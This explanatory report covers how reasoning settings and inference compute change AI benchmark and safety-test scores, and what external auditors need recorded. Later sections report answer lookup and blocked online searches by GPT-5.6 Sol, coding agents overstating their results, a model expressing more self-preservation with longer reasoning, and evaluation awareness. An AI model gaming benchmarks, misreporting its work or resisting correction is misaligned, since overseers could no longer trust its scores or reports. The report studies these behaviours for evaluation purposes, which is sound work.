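# Disclosure of Reasoning Settings and Inference Compute to External Auditors

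## How reasoning settings work and who needs to know them

Most large language models on sale today write out intermediate work before they answer, and their developers let users choose how much of that work a model does. This choice can change a test result a great deal. The non-profit foundation ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% with its reasoning control at "low" and 62.7% at "max", on the same games and with the same surrounding software. An outsider who sees the first score without the setting cannot tell whether it reflects a limit of the model or a choice by the tester. The second score is misleadingly high if the people who use the model run it at a lower setting.

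### Tokens, compute and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or a piece of one. Reasoning tokens are the ones it produces while working towards an answer. Every token takes computation, so a model that reasons for longer uses more inference compute, meaning the computing spent when a trained model answers or works on a task. (Researchers also call it test-time compute. The computing spent on training is a separate matter.)

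Outsiders can usually learn how many reasoning tokens a model produced, but they cannot read them. OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning text out of its API, the interface through which other software calls the model, but reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response and bills them as output. Anthropic returns at most a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, and many of the models return an empty field unless the user asks for the summary. Google also returns summaries and a count of the hidden tokens.

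The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and limits during a task. It can affect results as much as any reasoning control. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games in that harness and 38.3% in one that kept the reasoning and summarised old history, a technique called compaction. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reported, that its official scores use one standard approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons stay fair. Both positions are defensible, since a common harness compares models under equal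 conditions and a developer's own harness is closer to what customers get. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both kinds of harness. With OpenAI's features, GPT-6 Astra scores 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at max. The effort setting moved its score by 45 points in the standard harness but makes little difference here because the model has almost nothing left to gain.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts to get the strongest performance a model can give. A tester who does too little of it will underestimate the model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release.

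### Effort labels

The most common control is a reasoning effort setting, a word such as "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" or "max" that the user sends with the request to make the model reason more or less. The available settings vary by model.

OpenAI has not published how its labels work. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, infers a likely mechanism from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to run. There the label is simply a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. Such a line would do little in a model that had never met it in training, and Raschka describes two ways for a developer to give it a meaning. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which the training examples pair each label with responses that contain the desired amount of reasoning. The other uses reinforcement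 learning: the developer rewards correct answers, charges for length, and lets the charge depend on the label. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab with an effort scale from 0 to 1, the reward would look roughly like this:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that effort. The penalty is larger at low effort than at high effort, so training favours shorter reasoning when the requested effort is low. The lab has not disclosed its exact formula. DeepSeek used a more elaborate method for its V4 model. It trained separate specialists for the different modes, with their own length penalties, and then trained a single model to reproduce them all.

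Neither recipe fixes a number of tokens. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation page for this control, describes the label as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". On Claude models, the label also affects the visible answer and the number of tool calls. Anthropic warns that a given level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5, and advises users to retest the levels. "High" is therefore relative to each model, and two models set to "high" may have used quite different amounts of compute.

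Even for a single model, a higher reasoning setting does not always cost more. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $38,166 to run at low effort and $26,098 at max effort. ARC Prize does not explain why the max-effort run cost less. Perhaps the model worked out the games earlier at max effort and needed fewer calls to finish them.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested how a lower effort label changes a run of gpt-oss. They took questions that the model had finished at low or medium effort, cut off the high-effort run at the same length, and compared the answers. The lower-effort answers were more accurate. Under a 512-token limit, most of this advantage came from cases where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When neither had finished, the differences were smaller and mixed. High effort could still reach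 better final accuracy if allowed to run to the end. In these models, then, a lower label mostly makes the model stop sooner, and a tester who combines high effort with a tight output limit may get a worse score than one who chose "low". An effort label is therefore incomplete without the output limit.

### Thinking budgets

A thinking budget is the maximum number of reasoning tokens a model may use in one call. Anthropic says in its documentation for earlier Claude models that the model may well not use the whole budget, especially above 32,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts budgets up to 24,576 tokens. Setting the budget to 0 turns reasoning off, and setting it to −1 lets the model set the amount.

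How firmly the limit holds depends on how it is enforced. Google Cloud calls the budget an upper limit, but Google warns in its developer guide that a model might exceed it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra can be held to a stricter limit. Raschka explains that the software calling the model prompts it to finish reasoning near the limit and, if it continues, closes the reasoning block and has it write its answer. Stating a limit in the prompt has much less effect. When Carlon and colleagues raised the limit stated in Qwen3-14B's prompt 32-fold, from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length of its reasoning on graduate-level science questions went from 3,740.5 to 3,925 tokens.

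Developers are moving from numerical reasoning budgets to effort labels, and testing tools and services differ in how they convert labels to budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, a software package that can run the same test on many companies' models. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, the part of Inspect's documentation on these controls, notes that Anthropic and Google have both deprecated the budget in favour of effort labels. For older models that accept only budgets, Inspect converts "medium" to 10,000 tokens and "high" to 16,000. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, instead sets the budget at a fraction of the maximum output length. The fraction for "medium" is one half, so a maximum of 64,000 tokens gives a budget of 32,000. Two testers could thus both report "Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium effort" in good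 faith when one had allowed more than three times as much reasoning as the other.

### Adaptive reasoning

In current models, the user's setting is often only a starting point. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes how Claude assesses each request to determine whether to reason and for how long. No effort level guarantees any reasoning on a particular request. Follow-up calls that only process a tool's output may skip reasoning even at "max", and reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models behave similarly. UK AISI notes that they treat the effort label as a ceiling and may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt they assess as easy, even at higher levels.

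The wording of a prompt also affects how much a model reasons. Anthropic tells users that they can append "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage reasoning on that turn, or ask for a direct answer to discourage it. A sentence like that in a test prompt changes the amount of reasoning, but the effort field in the log stays the same.

The token count is more useful to an outsider than the effort label, because it shows how much the model reasoned and not just which setting the tester requested. Anthropic's sample response shows 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. A tester who saves these counts can check later whether a "high" run reasoned on every question or skipped reasoning on half of them.

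### Pro modes

A system can also use inference compute for parallel sampling, which means running several attempts at once and then choosing or combining their answers, for example by taking the most common one. Some companies sell such modes under the name "pro". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI judged that its safety results for the ordinary setting were "strong proxies" for the parallel one and did not rerun the tests there. That judgement may have been right, but readers know that the pro setting was not measured directly only because OpenAI disclosed it.

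Since GPT-5.6, API users have been able to turn on pro mode separately from setting the effort level. OpenAI describes the mode as performing more model work and returning a single final answer. Users pay for all the tokens used in that work. OpenAI's description does not specify how many attempts are made, how the final answer is reached, or whether the extra work runs in parallel. Because mode and effort are independent, "GPT-5.6 at medium effort" could refer to two configurations with different costs.

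Other companies do not separate depth from breadth. According to UK AISI, the effort setting on one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 controls how many agents work together on a problem.

### Automatic routing

With routing, the system rather than the user chooses which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them for each message in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the router weighed the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of both models handled further messages. OpenAI also kept training the router on how people used the product, so a test of "GPT-5" in ChatGPT could have reached a different mix of models when repeated a month later. Developers using the API could call the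 reasoning models directly. OpenAI planned from the start to merge the parts into one model.

Providers can also route requests less visibly, through model names. Some names, such as "gemini-flash-latest", carry no version number and point to whichever model is newest. Others keep working after the original model is retired. Mistral retired its Magistral reasoning models in 2026, and requests for them now go to newer models that do not reason unless the user turns reasoning on, as UK AISI records.

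### Budgets for a whole task

An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, and one attempt at a task may involve hundreds of model calls. A thinking budget applies to a single call, while a token budget limits the total tokens the model may use across all calls in one attempt.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one such control. The user sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and the system shows Claude a running countdown. In Anthropic's worked example, a user allows 100,000 tokens for a code security review. Claude uses 15,000 on reasoning, two tool calls and a final report, and the tools' outputs add 4,000, leaving 81,000. The software resends the history with each call, but the countdown includes it only once. Claude may exceed the budget because the countdown is only a hint, but the model reasons less as the remainder shrinks, whatever the effort label.

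Anthropic enforces two other limits. One caps the output of each request and cuts the text off when the model reaches the cap. The other, described in *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), caps the money spent in a whole session on Anthropic's hosted agent service and pauses the agent when spending reaches the cap. Testers also commonly build their own limits into the harness.

An output cap can spoil a test without anyone noticing. OpenAI's cap covers hidden reasoning as well as visible text, so a model can reach it before starting its answer. The API then marks the response as incomplete. If the tester's software scores that response as wrong, the result looks like a failure of ability. OpenAI recommends initially leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and visible text.

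### What "default" means

Many test reports say that the tester used default settings, or do not mention settings, which usually means the tester used the defaults. The phrase "default settings" has no common meaning. The table gives a selection from Inspect's documentation as of 22 November 2026.

| Model | Effort if the user sets nothing | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | high | yes, at "high" or below |
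| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | no |
| GPT-6 Luna | medium | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | no |
| Grok 4.6 | high | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | yes |
| GLM-5.3 (through the host Fireworks) | max | yes |
| Mistral Medium (version 2604) | none | already off |

A comparison of these models "at default" would compare GLM-5.3 at its highest setting with a Mistral model that does not reason. The default can also change within one product line, as the two Claude rows show. Anthropic notes that a request that omits the effort setting runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, so changing only the model name in such a request also changes the effort level.

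The documents sometimes disagree about default effort settings. UK AISI lists the default for Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 as "adaptive", meaning that the models choose their own effort. Anthropic lists "high" for all three and warns users that "adaptive" is not an effort level. For Gemini 3 Flash, UK AISI lists "medium" and Google lists "high", though UK AISI's entry is for a preview version, which may explain the difference. A developer is the better authority on its own API. But an auditor who finds an empty effort field in an old test log will need to find out which setting the server used on that date, and the developer's current documentation may not include it.

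The meaning of "none" is even less clear. When a tester asks for "none", Inspect turns reasoning off on Claude Opus 5 but cannot do so on Opus 5.5, which keeps reasoning at its usual effort. For some hosting services, including Groq, Inspect omits the setting, so the host's default applies. GPT-6 Astra returns an error for "none", yet ARC Prize's results for that model include a row labelled "none", with a score of 35.2%, twice the score at "low". ARC Prize does not explain the row, but the request may have omitted the setting and got the default, since the run's score and cost ($49,791) are close to those of the medium run (38.6% and $48,090).

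A server can also run a different reasoning setting from the one a tester requests. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro currently runs requests for "low" effort at high effort, and that DeepSeek intends to change this.

### Who the outsiders are

Several kinds of organisation depend on this information. Government institutes such as UK AISI test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks, also run their own tests. These external evaluators most need to know which settings exist, because a test for dangerous abilities may be reassuring only because it left out the strongest available mode.

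Benchmark operators need to publish separate results for each configuration. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for example, plots one model at different reasoning levels as separate, connected points. New laws are beginning to create a role for external auditors, who check a developer's claims, records or conduct against a standard and may also run tests. An auditor has to establish whether the configuration behind a safety claim is the one that customers can use. A score alone is of little help for this, so the auditor also needs the record of how the developer obtained it.

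### The minimum record

A record with seven entries is enough to identify a tested configuration.

| Entry | What the tester writes down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The exact versioned name, and whether access was through the developer's API, a reseller or an app | A router or an unversioned name leads to another model |
| Effort | The label sent, any value the software put in its place, and the mode (standard or pro); "not set" if nobody set it | The reader assumes a default that did not apply |
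| Budgets | Thinking budget, output cap per request and token budget per attempt, each marked as enforced or advisory | A cut-off answer passes for a wrong one |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each task, retries included | Ten tries look like one |
| Selection rule | How the tester got from several attempts to one result: first answer, average, majority vote or best | A best-of-ten score passes for typical performance |
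| Harness | Name and version, the tools, and what it keeps of earlier reasoning | The reader credits the model with the work of the software, or blames it for a fault there |
| Date | The days on which the test ran | The server's behaviour has changed since |

The number of reasoning tokens used should appear beside these entries wherever the API reports it, because the settings alone do not determine that number for adaptive models.

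ARC Prize's post reporting a 62.7% score for GPT-6 Astra includes much of the information in this record. It gives the effort, harness and cost of the run, and refers readers to a public code repository and testing policy for how both harnesses work. It identifies the model only as "Astra", without a versioned name, and does not give the number of attempts at each game that the score is based on.

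## How much results change with inference compute

An auditor who finds a setting missing from a test report needs to know how much that setting could have changed the score. Extra compute barely changes scores on some benchmarks, but on others it determines whether a model finishes a task.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The most detailed evidence comes from UK AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which gave models token budgets well above the usual ones and recorded how scores rose as the models used more tokens. The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The paper also includes results that UK AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and the other with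 five. The main experiment kept reasoning effort at a high setting, with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so it measures the effect of the token budget rather than that of the effort label.

The harness allowed more tokens, compacted the history once it passed 130,000 tokens, and let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Models were run in two conditions. Without feedback, the reply to every submission was "Your answer has been saved". With feedback, the reply showed whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt stopped at the first fully correct answer. In both conditions, an attempt also ended if a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be the same answer. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. The cybersecurity results all come from runs with feedback.

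| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a command-line terminal) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | all six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | some |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | mostly the newer ones |
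| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | one or two of six |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | none |
| Cyber CTFs (short hacking challenges) | 71 | – | 50 million | not calculated | all ten |
| The Last Ones (one simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | not calculated | three of five |

The two large gains are uncertain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points, and the 11.7-point gain has a margin of error of ±11.0 points. The margin of error on Humanity's Last Exam is ±10.4 points.

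A reported gain from extra compute is hard to interpret without both the starting and final token budgets. The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the researchers measured it from the upper end of the usual budget range, so the budget rose by only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. If scores rise with the logarithm of tokens, that amounts to about 9 points for a tenfold increase, not far below the figure for FrontierMath. UK AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, measures from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, without specifying whether that is relative or in percentage points.

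The usual budgets were hard to establish. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not state how many answers a model could submit. For the two software benchmarks, the researchers had to estimate token budgets from published time limits and caps on turns.

### The curve and its slope at the cap

An inference-scaling curve plots performance against the inference compute allowed. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs from individual attempts. For attempt i, let sᵢ be the best score that any of its submissions earned, which is 1 or 0 on most of the benchmarks, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. Then

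Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ(t) over all N attempts

An attempt scores zero until the model has spent enough tokens to reach its best result, and it gets that result's score from then on. The height of the curve at 2 million tokens is the average score if every attempt had stopped there.

To judge whether a curve had flattened by the end of the test, the researchers calculated

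g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The measure g is the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted to a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scored 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, g would be 1.5 / log₁₀(2), or about 5 points. They describe growth as weak when g is below 1 point. The table's last column shows g.

The curve is biased upward because each attempt keeps its best score. It cannot fall even if the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, as happened on HealthBench. When the researchers instead scored the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. A customer who receives one final answer may therefore get worse results than the curve suggests.

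Many of the points gained came from letting the model resubmit answers. Scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent simple guessing, but a model still has an advantage if it can keep trying until someone confirms its answer, and few users could provide that confirmation. Such feedback is realistic for code that can be checked with tests.

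Newer models generally made better use of large compute budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks more consistently. Testing with a low compute cap can therefore underestimate a newer model's ability more than an older one's, which makes the two harder to compare.

### Long tasks

The evidence that large inference budgets improve results is strongest in cybersecurity. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a security company that also tests models, reported that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a roughly logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the institute's tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

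The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. No model that UK AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

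UK AISI reports that, across its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour. Token use varies widely around this trend, but the trend implies that a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

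Inference compute affects time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% cyber horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate needs caution because it is partly extrapolated. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the suite.

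By contrast, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, it described the effect of going beyond 5 million as "modest". The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. To plot performance against tokens used, METR counted every attempt still unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure, much as McFadyen and colleagues did.

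Several differences could explain the contrast with the cyber results. The harness used more tokens per action for this model than for others, and METR warns against comparing token totals directly between models. The tasks still unsolved at 5 million tokens may also have been too hard for the model at any token budget. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex harness and a simple one with compaction, and both appeared to do worse than METR's standard harness. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

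Low-budget scores read off a high-budget run may also be inaccurate, because a model told it has 32 million tokens may work differently from one told it must finish within 1 million. METR saw some scores jump at the end of runs, after the harness reminded models to submit because their tokens were running out. An earlier reminder would probably have produced some of those successes sooner, so this method may understate what a model can do with a small budget and exaggerate the benefit of a large one.

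### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. For 12 attempts, P = 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 therefore has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in a dozen tries. Reaching a 90% chance takes 45 attempts.

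The average number of attempts per success is 1/p, which here is 20. UK AISI reports an average cost of around $10 per run at its 50-million-token limit, so at that price a success would cost about $200. Irregular measures cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure first falls as the token budget rises, because more attempts get far enough to succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants results cheaply, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability may need a larger one.

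The 46% figure depends on assumptions that are often false. A reported 5% may be an average over many tasks. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 12 attempts per task still give a 5% success rate. If it has a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks and none on the rest, 12 attempts give 36%. An auditor therefore needs success rates for individual tasks before using the formula.

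Attempts can also fail for the same reason, such as a broken tool or an instruction that the model misreads every time. McFadyen and colleagues found that most unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting near-identical answers within a single attempt. Fresh attempts may vary more, but the same behavior can recur.

In an attack on a live system, the first failure may alert the defenders and spoil later attempts. UK AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a repeated-attempts calculation based on them would overestimate the attacker's chance of success. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a stolen password but difficult with a correct medical diagnosis.

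If the total token budget is fixed, more attempts leave fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, counting success if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts. Splitting the budget on FrontierMath began to help only at 9 to 10 million total tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

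According to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR staff expected performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as they added attempts, but it kept improving. A single attempt did usually level off over time. More attempts help because agents can see their scores on most of the tasks, so simple software can run many attempts and keep the best. A tester who allowed only one attempt would see a plateau that a determined user could exceed by running more.

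### When more reasoning does not help

The studies above varied the token budget. Studies that varied the effort setting had more mixed results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across many benchmarks, higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. Accuracy fell in some of those 21 runs and stayed the same in others. The models tested (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini) are now old.

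Newer results suggest that the lowest settings can hurt performance and that differences among higher settings are harder to detect. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyses of particle-physics data and scores them against an expert's analysis. On one task, all three low-effort sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% or less. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but three sessions per level are too few to rank these settings, since the medium scores alone ranged from 8% to 89%. Max cost about twice as much as medium, $69 against $34 per session, without a visible improvement in score.

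In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), by contrast, reasoning effort made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the basic test episodes at the lower setting and 100% at the higher one. In a harder version, the rate rose from 10% to 90%. The model's token use hardly changed between settings, so the extra reasoning apparently saved tokens elsewhere.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, with eight current models on four benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed tasks they had solved at a lower setting. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. However, each model tried each agent task only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs found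 such reversals at about the rate expected by chance. The drop is therefore weak evidence that xhigh makes the model worse, but the results do show that one run at the top setting can miss tasks the model is able to solve.

Their second finding, which matters more to an auditor, is that GPT-5.6 Sol looked up answers more often at higher effort. The standard SWE-Bench Pro files include each project's history, which can contain the correct fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Part of the apparent benefit of effort on the original benchmark may therefore have come from looking up answers, and an auditor could not tell this from a scaling curve alone.

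*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks constructed so that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. One task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right. When the prompt asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with the irrelevant probabilities and about 80% with the code. In its written reasoning, the model kept returning to the irrelevant details.

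The researchers also ran the models without setting a reasoning length, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since a model may also write more when it is already getting the question wrong. The effect also varied by model and task. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on the Python version when the researchers set the effort level, and models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this failure, so their results don't measure how common it is in practice, but they do show that the highest setting is not always the strongest.

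### Refusals, deception and evaluation awareness

Safety tests also measure what a model is willing to do, and changing its reasoning effort may affect this differently from its abilities. Gema and colleagues asked models about traits such as self-preservation and varied how long they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish to preserve itself when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. The researchers state their conclusion cautiously, and answers to a questionnaire are only indirect evidence of behaviour. They also cite earlier work in which longer reasoning made models more robust, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

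The clearest behavioural change appears in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, even in the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, where network restrictions blocked such searches. A tester who ran only the low setting would not have seen how common this behaviour becomes at xhigh. Longer runs give the model more chances to try a shortcut, which may explain part of the difference.

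More effort does not necessarily make an agent's reports about its own work more reliable. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents often claimed better results than an independent evaluation found. On one measure, this happened in 83% of Claude Code's runs and about half of Codex's, with no sign of improvement as effort rose. The comparison between the two agents is only descriptive because they checked their work in different ways. Overconfidence differs from deception, which requires an intention to mislead.

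Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can depend on how much compute the tester uses. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave more compute to the auditor, a model that plays the user and simulates the environment in an automated safety test. The auditor drafted several versions of each action and kept the one that looked most like ordinary use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model under test, the share of comparisons in which the test looked more realistic than an actual conversation rose from 10% to 26%, and the model voiced suspicion less often. Spending similar compute on a longer audit (235 turns instead of 30) uncovered more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Because the tester's compute can also change a safety result, it should be recorded too.

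That experiment did not vary the tested model's own effort. Doing so would raise a measurement problem, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. At low effort, it could mention a suspicion less often simply because it writes less reasoning. None of these results shows how refusal rates change with effort, and none isolates deception. They give an auditor no grounds for assuming that a refusal rate measured at one setting holds at another. OpenAI made that kind of assumption when it judged that ordinary GPT-5 results were good proxies for its parallel mode.

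### When a score is only a lower bound

A score is a lower bound when the model could have done better with more compute. UK AISI infers this when the score is still rising with compute at the end of a test. Its time-horizon estimates are lower bounds by design, because it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models and over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest cyber tasks with that cap. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed, so the cap caused its recorded failures on that task.

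This matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, the gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, and the model would score about 17% at 10 million tokens and 23% at 20 million. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%. The same model would then fall below the threshold if tested with 10 million tokens but require the safeguards if tested with 20 million. At the prices UK AISI reports, the larger budget would cost only a few dollars more per attempt, which an attacker could afford.

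An evaluator who sees a rising curve can raise the budget until the curve flattens, or report the result as a minimum. Extrapolating takes less compute than raising the budget but is riskier, because the logarithmic pattern must stop somewhere below 100% and could stop much earlier. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though only for the harness and method tested. Longer attempts barely changed HealthBench results, but when McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of ten short attempts at the same total cost, the share of successes rose from 50% to 78%.

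A generous limit also proves little if the model does not use it. The PostTrainBench test gives agents 10 hours to train a small language model. According to joelbkr, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

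## Comparing models tested at different settings

When scores depend on how much compute a tester allows, the setting chosen for each model can determine which one scores higher.

### Why "high" is not a common unit

Raschka's account of how developers train effort labels helps explain why the same label can stand for different amounts of reasoning. If the reward is correctness minus a penalty for each token, a well-trained model keeps reasoning until the penalty for more tokens would exceed the gain in its chance of being right. In such a model, "high" sets the penalty per token rather than the number of tokens. Two developers can choose different penalties for the same label, and even with the same penalty, a model that still gains from further reasoning will write more than one that has already found its answer.

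Retraining can change both the penalty and the number of tokens the model needs to solve a problem, which may be why the same label produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The scales also differ in length. "High" is the top setting on gpt-oss, but GPT-6 Astra has two settings above it, "xhigh" and "max".

Testers who compare models from different developers must decide which reasoning settings correspond. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and treated both as high reasoning effort. They capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, which limited how much the models' reasoning could differ in length, but below the cap the length still depended on the model.

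### Four ways to match two models

The simplest rule is to test both models at settings with the same label. This shows customers what they get if they choose that label for either model. It is a poor test of which model reasons better, because one may have used several times as much compute as the other.

Matching tokens shows which model makes better use of a given amount of text. It is a better basis for comparing abilities, but the amount of computation per token varies. Developers split text into tokens differently, and a large model usually does more computation for each token than a small one. The token total also depends on what the tester counts. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning together, so a long history that the harness resends with every call uses up the budget even if the model writes little. Two models with the same budget may also use different amounts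 of it, since one may stop long before the other.

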